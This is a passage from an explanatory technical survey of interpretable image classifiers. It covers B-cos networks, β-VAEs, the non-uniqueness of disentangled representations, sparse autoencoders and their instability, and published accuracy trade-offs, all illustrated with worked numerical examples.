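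*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study did not show prototype explanations as the networks use them, because it hid the similarity values and showed the prototypes one class at a time. The paper also objects that the study asked for finely graded ratings of vague qualities, which people give inconsistently. The point about hidden values is fair, since a match of 6.5 is much stronger evidence than one of 1.4, and the pictures alone may not show the difference. But the objection concerns only prototype networks, so it does not explain why the other explanations also made people trust wrong predictions.

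### B-cos networks

BagNets and ProtoPNet simplify only the end of the calculation and leave the convolutional layers opaque. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) changes the calculation in every layer so that a program can trace a class score back to the pixels.

In an ordinary unit, the weighted sum of the inputs, w · x, equals |w||x| cos θ, where |w| and |x| are the lengths of the lists of weights and inputs and θ is the angle between them. A B-cos unit first scales its weights to length 1, which gives ŵ, and then multiplies the sum by a power of the cosine:

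output = (ŵ · x) · |cos θ|^(B−1)

The constant B sets how strongly poor alignment between the weights and the input reduces the unit's output. Suppose the weights are (1, 0) and the input is (3, 4). The ordinary weighted sum is 3 and the input has length 5, so the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. With B = 2, the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Weights of (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as the input and give 5, the largest output for this input from any weights of length 1.

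A unit can therefore reach its maximum only if its weights have the same pattern as its input. Because the classification loss rewards a high score for the correct class, training tends to align the weights in every layer with patterns typical of that class. A later paper, *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023), describes the resulting weights as "angular prototypes". As with ProtoPNet's prototypes, the network measures how similar an input is to them, but it compares directions instead of distances.

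### How a B-cos network reduces to one linear map

For a given input, a B-cos unit gives the same output as a linear unit with rescaled weights. In the example, multiplying the weights (1, 0) by 0.6 gives (0.6, 0), and 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 1.8. Because this holds for every unit in a layer, each layer acts as a matrix for a given input, and multiplying the matrices of successive layers gives a single matrix.

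For example, suppose two units in the first layer have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosines with the input (3, 4) are 0.6 and 0.8, so they output 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. A unit in the second layer with weights (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of about 0.99 with (1.8, 3.2), so its output is about 3.61.

Multiplying the rescaled weights along each path gives 0.99 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.36 for the first input and 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.63 for the second. The network therefore acts on this input vector as the linear map (0.36, 0.63). The first input contributes about 1.07 and the second about 2.54, for a total output of 3.61.

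In a real network, the inputs are the colour values of the pixels. A program can draw the map for a class as a picture, or multiply it by the pixel values to show how much each pixel contributed to the score. To allow this, the researchers give each pixel six values: red, green, blue, and 1 minus each of them. With only the usual three values, a black pixel would be (0, 0, 0) and could never contribute to the score.

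Ordinary ReLU networks also reduce to a linear map for each image, plus a constant from the biases. The map alone omits this constant, so its contributions do not add up to the class score. It also usually looks like noise. B-cos networks have no biases inside the network, so the contributions do add up to the score, and the pressure on the weights to align with the input makes the maps resemble the objects.

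Normalisation layers in modern networks add constants of their own, so in the 2023 study Böhle and colleagues removed these as well as the biases. They also found that networks with normalisation layers and many classes tended to rely on evidence against the wrong classes. To discourage this, they changed the training target for each wrong class from 0 to 1/C, where C is the number of classes. In vision transformers, a learned code for each patch's position still adds a contribution that a map of the pixels does not include.

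### One map for each image

The linear map is exact only for the image that produced it. If the input to the small network changes from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the map changes from (0.36, 0.63) to (0.44, 0.44), and the output is 3.07. The old map would have given 3.33. Each image has its own map, and none of these maps describes how the network generates a map from an image.

A contribution also does not predict how the score would change if that part of the image changed. For the single unit with weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4), the second input contributes 0 × 4 = 0. But setting it to 0 makes the input (3, 0), which aligns perfectly with the weights, so the output rises from 1.8 to 3. A part of the image that contributes nothing in a B-cos network can therefore still lower the score by worsening the alignment, whereas in a BagNet, replacing the zero-scoring grass in the bicycle image with something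 else that scores zero would leave the score unchanged.

Böhle and colleagues used the grid pointing game to test whether the maps highlight the right region. They combined nine photographs of different classes into a three-by-three grid and measured what share of the positive contributions to each class fell on the correct photograph. An even spread would score 1/9, or 11%. B-cos networks came close to a perfect score and did better than every post-hoc method tested on ordinary networks.

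The test favours clear cases, because the researchers built the grids from images the network had classified correctly and with high confidence. It also checks only which photograph a contribution falls on, so a dog classifier that relied entirely on collars would score as well as one that relied on ears.

The same method can explain units in the middle of a network. In a B-cos DenseNet-121, Böhle and colleagues showed units that responded specifically to wheels, faces or eyes across changes in colour, size and pose. They checked 100 images per unit by hand. Several other units responded to watermarks, which can help a classifier if they appear only on images of some classes. These are selected examples, so they do not show how many units in the network have a single meaning.

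*COMIX (2025)* builds prototype explanations on B-cos networks. Tracing a prototype match back through the network's own weights to the pixels could avoid the uncertain step of enlarging a coarse similarity map.

### Converting trained networks

B-cos networks originally had to be trained from scratch, which takes a lot of compute for large models. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) showed how to convert trained networks into B-cos networks. An ordinary ReLU network is equivalent to a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases, apart from a few implementation details.

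One of these details is that the network takes six colour values instead of three. The conversion splits each first-layer weight w into w/2 for a colour and −w/2 for its complement. Image classifiers usually subtract the average from each colour value and divide by its standard deviation, so if red becomes 0.5, its complement becomes −0.5. With a weight of 4, the two halves give 2 × 0.5 + (−2) × (−0.5) = 2, the same as the original weight gave. The conversion also keeps the ReLUs and does not scale the weights to length 1, so the network's output is unchanged at this point.

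Arya and colleagues then set B to 2 and all the biases to zero. These steps do change the output, so the network needs further training on its original task. The researchers also tried making the changes gradually, but making them all at once worked about as well and was simpler.

Removing the biases had a large effect on the explanations. The linear maps of an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 21.4% in the grid pointing game. After conversion, the maps scored 47.2% with biases and 87.6% without them. The score without biases was about the same as that of a B-cos network trained from scratch.

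Across twelve convolutional networks and vision transformers, conversion improved the score by 33 to 71 percentage points. The converted networks were on average 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, and five were more accurate than the ordinary networks they came from. Ten of the twelve matched the accuracy of their from-scratch counterparts, on average after about a third of the 90 passes through the training data. That average excludes the training of the original networks. It also excludes the other two networks, the largest hybrids of convolutional network and transformer, which never matched their counterparts' accuracy.

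Conversion produces a new network with different weights, and the new network's maps explain only that network. This is enough if the new network replaces the original. But if a company kept using the original and converted a copy only to explain it, the maps could be wrong about the original, just as other explanations based on an imitation of a network can be.

Arya and colleagues also converted a ResNet-50 version of CLIP. They trained the converted network to closely reproduce the original's image embeddings, the lists of numbers that CLIP compares with a text. The maps can show which pixels make an image match a phrase such as "A photo of a cow", even though the network was not trained on a fixed list of classes. The converted CLIP was less accurate than the original but came closer to its accuracy than an earlier method that attached a linear layer to a B-cos network.

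How clear the CLIP maps look depends on which score they explain. The last layer combines vectors from different positions in the image. When the researchers explained the average match between these vectors and the text, the contributions were spread widely. Giving more weight to the best-matching vectors concentrated the contributions on the object. But CLIP does not normally use these weights to compare an image with a text, so the sharpest maps explain a slightly different score from the one CLIP produces.

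## Separating features without labels

BagNets, ProtoPNet and B-cos networks need class labels for training. An autoencoder does not, because it learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted middle layer. A β-VAE learns features directly from images this way, while a sparse autoencoder describes the features in one layer of an already trained network.

### The β-VAE

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, wanted a network to discover the independent factors behind a set of images, such as a shape's position and size, without labels for any of them. They modified the variational autoencoder (VAE), which has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an image into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of a few latent variables. The program then draws a random value for each variable from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation,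 and the decoder reconstructs the image from these values. The loss is

Loss = reconstruction error + β · Σⱼ ½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²)

The sum measures how far the latent variables are from standard normal variables, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. β is 1 in an ordinary VAE and usually larger in a β-VAE.

If the encoder gave μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the sum would be zero, but the decoder would receive only noise. Suppose it encodes a shape's horizontal position as μ = 2 with σ = 0.5. The sum is then ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) ≈ 2.3. A more precise code with σ = 0.1 raises the sum to about 3.8. The extra precision adds 1.5 to the loss when β is 1 and 6 when β is 4, so it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than that.

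A larger β makes the latent variables noisier. If the decoder receives only a shape's rough position, it can minimise its average error by drawing a blurred shape that covers all the likely positions. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) lists poorer reconstruction among the method's limitations.

To see why a larger β also favours independent variables, we can average the sum over all images:

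average = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

I(x; z) is the information that the latent variables z carry about the image x. The other term measures how far q(z), the overall distribution of the latent variables, is from p(z), in which they are independent and standard normal. Increasing β lowers both terms, so the variables become more independent but carry less information about the image.

*Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), a forerunner of the β-VAE, reports that good disentanglement generally required a β above 1, but that too large a β made it worse. Reconstruction quality was a poor indicator of how well the factors were separated.

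### Why images alone do not determine the factors

Learned variables can be independent of one another without matching the factors that actually vary in the images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that infinitely many entangled representations fit any set of images as well as the disentangled one.

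Two normal variables are enough to show the idea. Suppose that a shape's horizontal position z₁ and its size z₂ are independent standard normal variables. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the origin. We now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

When we square u₁ and u₂ and add them, the cross terms cancel, so u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂². A rotation also preserves area, so the new variables have the same density as the old ones and are also independent standard normal variables.

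Suppose one decoder draws images from z₁ and z₂. A second decoder could take u₁ and u₂, rotate them back, and do the same calculation. Both would produce every image with the same probability, but in the second, each variable would affect both position and size. For example, moving a shape from z = (1, 1) to z = (3, 1) changes only its position, but both rotated variables change, from (1.41, 0) to (2.83, −1.41). Rotating by any angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees has the same effect, so there are infinitely many entangled versions.

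The theorem covers any two or more independent factors with a probability density. If the factors are not normally distributed, we can transform each one separately into a normal variable, rotate the results, and then undo the transformations. As Locatello and colleagues note, the theorem therefore holds even for uniform distributions, which an ordinary rotation would change.

"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" concludes that disentanglement requires assumptions about both the model and the data, not that it is impossible in practice. The β-VAE makes one such assumption by having its encoder add separate noise to each latent variable. If the decoder needs position with noise of σ = 0.1 but size only with σ = 0.5, the encoder can provide this only by giving each factor its own axis. If both factors need the same precision, any rotation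 of the axes works equally well.

### An experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues tested how well such built-in preferences work by comparing the β-VAE with five related methods. They trained each method with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on seven datasets of simple images, such as shapes and cars. The true factors were known, so the researchers could score the results with six measures of disentanglement.

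The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed explained the remaining 41%. Because of the seed, runs with a poor setting often scored higher than runs with a good one.

Researchers could not recognise the good runs without labels, because reconstruction error and other label-free scores had no clear relationship with disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues also chose settings on one dataset and used them on another. The chosen settings did at least as well as a random choice in 59% of trials when the disentanglement measure stayed the same, and in 55% when it also changed. With the same dataset and measure but a new random seed, the figure was still only 81%.

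Higgins and colleagues suggested choosing β using weakly labelled data or by inspecting the results. But a person who inspects the results for recognisable factors also supplies supervision, though less than a full set of labels would.

The penalties did not fully achieve independence either. As the penalty increased, the randomly drawn latent values became less correlated, but for most methods the means became more correlated, and researchers normally use the means as the representation. Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably help a classifier learn from fewer examples. This is only weak evidence against disentanglement itself, because few of the models had separated the factors well. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures do not always agree on which representations are disentangled.

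### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

A few labels are enough to rule out the rotated variables in the example. Among shapes whose sizes we know, size correlates perfectly with z₂ but only at about 0.71 with each of u₁ and u₂.

Pairs of images can do the same without anyone naming a factor. The shapes at (1, 1) and (3, 1) have the same size. If we know that one factor is the same in both images, we can reject the rotated variables because both changed. A video can provide similar pairs, for instance when a shape moves between frames but keeps its size. Locatello and colleagues recommend research on grouped images, changes over time, and systems that can interact with what they observe.

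Sparsity is the assumption that most features are absent from most images. Suppose an image contains 3 units of wheel and no fur, so its correct description is (3, 0). On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the description becomes (2.12, −2.12), with two nonzero values instead of one. We can recover the original axes by looking for the ones that give the fewest nonzero values.

This argument also assumes that the features combine linearly. Independent component analysis, a classical method, can recover independent signals from a linear mixture if the signals are not normally distributed. Locatello and colleagues point out that no comparable result holds in general for nonlinear mixtures. A linear model fits raw pixels poorly, since moving a shape does not simply add one fixed pattern to the image. It may fit the channel values inside a trained network better, and sparse autoencoders rely on this.

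### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes the list of channel values h at one position in a layer and rewrites it as a combination of a few learned features:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

Here W_enc and b_enc are the encoder's weights and biases, and W_dec and b_dec are the decoder's. The list z contains the amount of each feature and usually has several times as many entries as the layer has channels. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. The constant λ sets how strongly training favours small values of z. The columns of W_dec are usually kept at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns.

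We can apply this to the earlier layer that stores wheel at (1, 0), fur at (−0.5, 0.87) and leaves at (−0.5, −0.87). These directions add up to zero, so a dictionary that contains all three has infinitely many exact descriptions of the channel values (1, 0):

| Wheel | Fur | Leaves | Penalty with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.7 |

The reconstruction error is zero in every row, but the penalty is lowest in the first, which is the correct description. Likewise, the exact description of (0.5, 0.87) with the lowest penalty is one unit of wheel and one of fur.

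When all three features are active together, they still cancel out, so no autoencoder can recover them. Even when a good description exists, the encoder may not produce it, because it has only one linear step and a ReLU. For example, if wheel and fur are both active, an encoder with the three feature directions as its weights and no biases outputs each at half strength, like the next layer in the earlier example.

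The penalty also makes correct values slightly too small. For a wheel on its own, the loss is (1 − z)² + 0.1z, which is lowest at z = 0.95. A popular variant, the TopK autoencoder, avoids this by keeping only the k largest values in z instead of penalizing their size.

The loss does not require a feature to match a human concept. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) argue that a large dictionary, nearly perpendicular directions and few active features may be necessary for readable features but are not sufficient. Researchers have to test separately whether people can interpret the features.

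### Missing curve detectors in InceptionV1

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1. Each autoencoder's dictionary had two to eight times as many entries as its layer had channels. Gorton trained the autoencoders on channel values from ten positions in every training image, sampling positions with large activations more often.

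Olah and colleagues had already identified several curve detectors in this network. *Curve Detectors*, a detailed study of these channels, found that each responds most strongly to curves of one orientation and less as the curve turns away from it. The study describes the channels as together covering all orientations, but Gorton found gaps. On artificial curves of many orientations and sizes, some dictionary features closely matched the known channels, while others responded to orientations that no single channel preferred. The network had apparently stored the detectors for those orientations across several channels.

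The autoencoder also separated some mixed channels. One channel responded to curves in two very different orientations. Most of its activity came from three dictionary features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. The maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, while those of the single-curve features rose. This supports the suspicion, but it also shows that the features depend on λ, which the researcher chooses.

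Gorton based the description of each feature on images from ten levels of activation, whereas many interpretability scores rely only on the strongest responses. The study, which Gorton calls "a very early report", presents selected examples and does not measure how many features are readable.

Some InceptionV1 layers have parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton at first trained autoencoders on only one branch in each of two such layers. A further experiment corrected one of the study's assumptions by training an autoencoder on all the branches of one of these layers, which found many features spread across branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the five-by-five branch had only about 80% of its positive weights there. The original features remain valid, but the single-branch dictionaries missed others spread across branches. In five later layers, *Uncovering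 Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) also found examples of features that specialise in one branch.

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, to recognise aircraft, then used sparse autoencoders to extract features from it. Several features matched visible parts of the aircraft. Sharma suppressed selected features and measured the change in the class scores to test whether the classifier used them. Some features still had mixed meanings, and the layer's coarse grid made it hard to locate what the features responded to.

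### Splitting a filter by its inputs

A mixed filter can also be split without a dictionary. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, assumed that a filter with two meanings receives its input from different channels for each meaning. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the 100 images that activate the filter most strongly.
2. For each image, calculate how much every channel i in the previous layer contributed to the filter's activation: Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂a/∂aᵢ, where aᵢ is the channel's value and a is the filter's.
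3. Group the images whose lists of contributions are similar.
4. Treat each group as a separate virtual filter, and assign any new image to the group with the closest average contributions.

Suppose a filter has a weight of 2 from a fur channel and 1 from a channel for straight lines. A dog image with channel values of (3, 0) gives contributions of (6, 0), and a maze image with channel values of (0, 6) gives contributions of (0, 6). The filter's activation is 6 in both cases, but the contributions separate the dog from the maze.

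Dreyer and colleagues tested the method on the second-to-last layer of three residual networks. It separated dogs from mazes in one filter and lipstick from boars in another. A few hundred of the 2,048 filters in ResNet-50 clearly benefited from being split, and the researchers infer that most of the others have a single meaning.

They used CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to measure how similar the images within each group were. By this measure, grouping images by contributions worked better than grouping them by the activations of the filter's own layer, since those activations also reflect unrelated objects elsewhere in the image. But CLIP similarity is not always a reliable measure. One filter responded to both toy windmills and dog ears, apparently because both contain triangles, yet CLIP placed the windmills and dogs in different groups.

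Because each virtual filter keeps the original activation, this method has no reconstruction error. However, it divides one filter at a time, so it would not find a curve detector spread across many channels. The researcher also has to choose the number of groups. When Dreyer and colleagues divided a filter with three apparent meanings into two groups, at least one group stayed mixed. The groups come only from the strongest responses, so they may not describe weaker ones.

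### Different seeds give different dictionaries

If a sparse autoencoder recovered the network's true features, retraining it with another random seed should give the same features in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize the similarity between them. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights were both matched to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

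Two autoencoders trained on a small language model, each with about 32,000 features, shared only 42% of them. Two trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders trained on the small model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had clear meanings, so a single training run can miss interpretable features.

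TopK autoencoders shared fewer features than those with the penalty λ Σᵢ zᵢ. Earlier studies of smaller autoencoders with this penalty had found that more than 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary usefully divides up a layer's activations but is not a complete list of the features the network uses.

More training data makes the features more stable, but an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well before its features are stable. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text). In one language model, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed its input almost as well as the full version, but only 2% of the features matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Ghosh and colleagues prove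 that the dictionaries converge as the data grows, but only if the best solution is unique apart from the order of its features. Locatello's theorem shows why this condition cannot be assumed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 to examine the features that fail to reappear from run to run. Many features returned in nearly every run, and a smaller group returned in almost none. Removing unstable features had little effect on the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four of them for every stable feature to allow for their lower activity.

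Together, the unstable features covered much the same directions in every run, although the individual features differed, so they were not simply noise. This resembles the rotated Gaussian, where the plane is fixed but its axes are not. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data whose true features they knew. They also collected stable features from several runs and used them to initialize a new autoencoder, which was more reproducible than an ordinary one and reconstructed the activations almost as well.

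### Anchoring the dictionary to real activations

The same instability occurs in vision networks. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce it by requiring every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations. For example, weighting the activations (4, 0) and (0, 2) by 0.25 and 0.75 gives the entry (1, 1.5). The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so an entry cannot point in a direction far from the data.

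Using every activation would take too much computation, so Fel and colleagues first reduced them to 32,000 cluster averages. Their relaxed version also allows each entry a small deviation from the weighted average:

D = WC + Λ

Here D is the dictionary, C contains the cluster averages, W contains the weights, and Λ contains the deviations, whose size is limited.

The table shows results for DINOv2, a vision transformer. Stability is the average cosine similarity between matching entries from different runs, so 1 means identical dictionaries. Convex NMF is an older method that also builds its entries from the data.

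| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with penalty λ Σᵢ zᵢ | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The relaxed archetypal autoencoder was almost as accurate as the TopK version and much more stable. But part of this stability may come from how the dictionary is initialized. The published code uses cluster averages instead of random directions, so runs that use the same averages begin with the same entries. Stability also does not show that the features are correct, since a method could make the same mistake every time.

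Fel and colleagues therefore ran two further tests, which included ResNet-50. They measured how closely each dictionary matched the directions that the final layer uses to score each class, where 1 is a perfect match. TopK dictionaries scored between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on their size, and archetypal ones between 0.58 and 0.62.

In the other test, each image was a collage of four objects from a set of nine to 20, and each object was supposed to activate its own feature. On ResNet-50, the TopK autoencoder averaged 81.5% accuracy and the relaxed archetypal one averaged 96.0%. The gap is larger than it looks, because always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with nine objects and 80% with 20.

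Even the best autoencoders in the table leave about 10% of the variance unexplained. If later layers use information from this remainder, an explanation based on the dictionary will omit it. DUNE avoids this problem because its parts add up exactly to the original channel values.

### Features that split as the dictionary grows

A larger dictionary reduces the reconstruction error, but it can divide one feature into several. Suppose that wheels and fur often appear together, as in photographs of dogs beside bicycles. The three-entry dictionary describes the channel values (0.5, 0.87) as one unit of wheels plus one unit of fur, with a penalty of 0.2. If we add a fourth entry along (0.5, 0.87), one unit of it gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 0.1. The new entry lowers the loss even though the first three could already represent the same values.

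Paulo and Belrose describe two related problems in language models. Several specific features in a large dictionary can replace one general feature in a small one, and a general feature can stop responding to inputs that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for words that start with L may stay inactive for "lion" because "lion" has its own feature, so the description "starts with L" would be wrong for that word.

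A property that varies continuously may have no natural number of features. Suppose a layer represents orientation as a point on a circle of radius 1, and one dictionary entry is active at a time. The largest squared error is 0.5 with four evenly spaced entries, about 0.15 with eight, and about 0.04 with 16. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that sparse autoencoders can lower their loss by covering such a circle with more and more entries, which may leave fewer for rarer features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports the same pattern in language models, with each feature responding to only a small range of a continuous concept.

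Curve orientation is also continuous. The InceptionV1 layer may therefore represent the orientations that the new curve detectors respond to, but the number of detectors depends on the size of the dictionary.

Common scores do not reliably reveal these problems. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built autoencoders in which either the feature directions or the pattern of activity was partly random. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and their features worked about as well for editing the network's behaviour. For vision networks, Chiaburu and colleagues found that the usual scores correlated neither with one another nor with a new score they had checked in a user study.

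Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, returned to paired images for a stricter test, generating pairs that differed in exactly one labelled attribute and checking whether the matching feature changed. Of the scores they compared, only their own score reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. On CLIP and DINOv2, larger dictionaries sometimes matched the attributes less well than smaller ones.

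## What interpretable features cost in accuracy

To measure how interpretable features affect accuracy, researchers compare an interpretable network with an ordinary one of the same basic design trained on the same images. In published comparisons, the interpretable network's accuracy ranges from more than four percentage points lower to almost eight points higher.

### Matched comparisons

The table shows the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly. The interpretable CNN figures come from Zhang and colleagues, the class-specific filter figures from Liang and colleagues, and the network decoupling figures from Li and colleagues. The other rows use the results published with each method. "One category" means the network only decides whether an image shows a particular animal. The VOC images show six kinds of animal and the ILSVRC images show 30.

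| Method and year | Network | Task | Ordinary | Modified | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable CNN, 2018 | VGG-16 | ILSVRC, one category | 98.58 | 96.67 | −1.91 |
| Interpretable CNN, 2018 | VGG-16 | VOC, one category | 98.66 | 95.39 | −3.27 |
| Interpretable CNN, 2018 | VGG-16 | VOC, six categories | 89.71 | 91.60 | +1.89 |
| Interpretable CNN, 2018 | VGG-M | VOC, six categories | 81.93 | 88.03 | +6.10 |
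| Compositional CNN, 2021 | ResNet-50 | VOC, one category | 97.88 | 97.30 | −0.58 |
| Compositional CNN, 2021 | DenseNet-121 | VOC, six categories | 91.28 | 91.75 | +0.47 |
| Class-specific filters, 2020 | ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 91.69 | 91.92 | +0.23 |
| Class-specific filters, 2020 | ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 69.76 | 67.84 | −1.92 |
| Network decoupling, 2019 | VGG-16 | ImageNet | 71.59 | 71.51 | −0.08 |
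| Network decoupling, 2019 | ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 69.76 | 67.62 | −2.14 |
| Concept bottleneck, joint training, 2020 | Inception-v3 | CUB, 200 species | 82.5 | 80.1 | −2.4 |
| ProtoPNet, 2018 | ResNet-34 | CUB, 200 species | 82.3 | 79.2 | −3.1 |
| ProtoPNet, 2018 | VGG-19 | CUB, 200 species | 75.1 | 78.0 | +2.9 |

These figures are dated because newer classifiers are much more accurate than AlexNet or the VGG networks. They are useful for comparing values within each row, but not for ranking the methods.

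In single-category classification of the VOC animals, the interpretable CNN was only 3.27 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary VGG-16, but it misclassified more than three times as many images (4.61% versus 1.34%).

The ImageNet rows are the hardest test because the networks have to choose among 1,000 classes. But part of the accuracy lost with decoupling came from making the networks faster. Li and colleagues set a target for the share of active filters, which halved the calculations in ResNet-18 and cut those in VGG-16 to less than a third.

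Concept whitening changed accuracy very little in its original tests on scene images, and B-cos networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary networks on ImageNet. Some converted B-cos networks were more accurate than the networks they were converted from, but they had also received extra training, which may account for some of the gain.

A BagNet loses more accuracy when its patches are smaller. Brendel and Bethge counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the five with the highest scores. By this measure, BagNet reached 87.6% on ImageNet with patches 33 pixels wide and 80.5% with patches 17 pixels wide, which is about the level of AlexNet. VGG-16, which can combine evidence from much larger regions, reached 90.1%.

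Methods that split features after training can avoid losing accuracy. DUNE, from 2026, leaves the original network's accuracy unchanged. However, such a method describes the mixed features without removing them from the network.

### Why the interpretable CNN both lost and gained

Zhang and colleagues made twelve comparisons with one category, using four networks and three datasets. The interpretable CNN was less accurate in all twelve, by 0.24 to 3.27 percentage points. They also made eight comparisons with several categories, and the interpretable CNN was more accurate in all of them, by 0.53 to 7.98 points.

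They suggest that the filter loss gives filters a clear meaning early in training, which makes later learning easier. This is possible, but the loss also acts from the start when training with one category, where accuracy fell. The compositional CNN also trains filters to respond consistently, yet its VGG-16 version was 2.2 points less accurate than the ordinary VGG-16 on the six VOC animals.

The filter loss may instead have reduced overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training images that do not help with new ones. The gains on the six VOC animals were largest for the networks that had done worst without the loss. With a standard softmax loss, accuracy rose 1.89 points from 89.71% for VGG-16, 6.10 points from 81.93% for VGG-M, and 7.98 points from 78.15% for VGG-S. The extra convolutional layer could also have contributed to the gains.

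In the 2019 extension, Zhang and colleagues tested networks that had the mask and the extra layer but not the filter loss. This allows us to divide up the change in accuracy on the VOC animals with one category:

| Network | Ordinary | Mask and extra layer only | With the filter loss as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 95.40 | 93.98 | 93.93 |
| VGG-M | 96.82 | 93.13 | 94.17 |
| VGG-S | 97.74 | 93.83 | 95.47 |
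| VGG-16 | 98.66 | 97.02 | 95.39 |

In AlexNet, VGG-M and VGG-S, the mask and the extra layer account for the entire drop in accuracy, and the filter loss either made almost no difference or recovered part of the drop. The filter loss lowered accuracy further only in VGG-16. The mask probably causes most of the drop, because it discards everything outside one small region of each feature map. Zhang and colleagues did not publish the same breakdown for multi-category classification, so the cause of the accuracy gains there remains unknown.

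Some of the gains are also hard to interpret because of how the study measured accuracy. In one version of the task, the network gave a separate yes-or-no answer for each category, and the researchers averaged the accuracy of these answers. If every image shows one of 30 animals, a network that always answers "no" is right 29 times out of 30, or 96.67% of the time. The ordinary VGG-M scored barely better, at 96.73%, so it was a very weak baseline for the interpretable version, which scored 97.99%.

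### Training for and against class selectivity

The interpretable CNN and class-specific filters both push each filter towards a single class. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained networks to have more or less of this selectivity to test whether it helps them.

Earlier studies mostly removed single channels from trained networks and measured the effect on performance. But several channels may serve the same function, so removing one may have little effect even if that function is essential. Removal also cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective channels, because the rest of the trained network has learned to depend on them.

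Leavitt and Morcos first averaged each feature map to get one value per image, and then averaged these values for each class. From the class averages, they calculated a selectivity index:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the mean over the other classes. If a channel averages 6 for cats and 2 for the other classes, its index is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A channel that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

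They then added the mean index to the training loss:

Loss = classification loss − α · (mean SI)

The mean weights all the convolutional layers equally. A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. The researchers trained 20 networks per setting, each with a different random seed.

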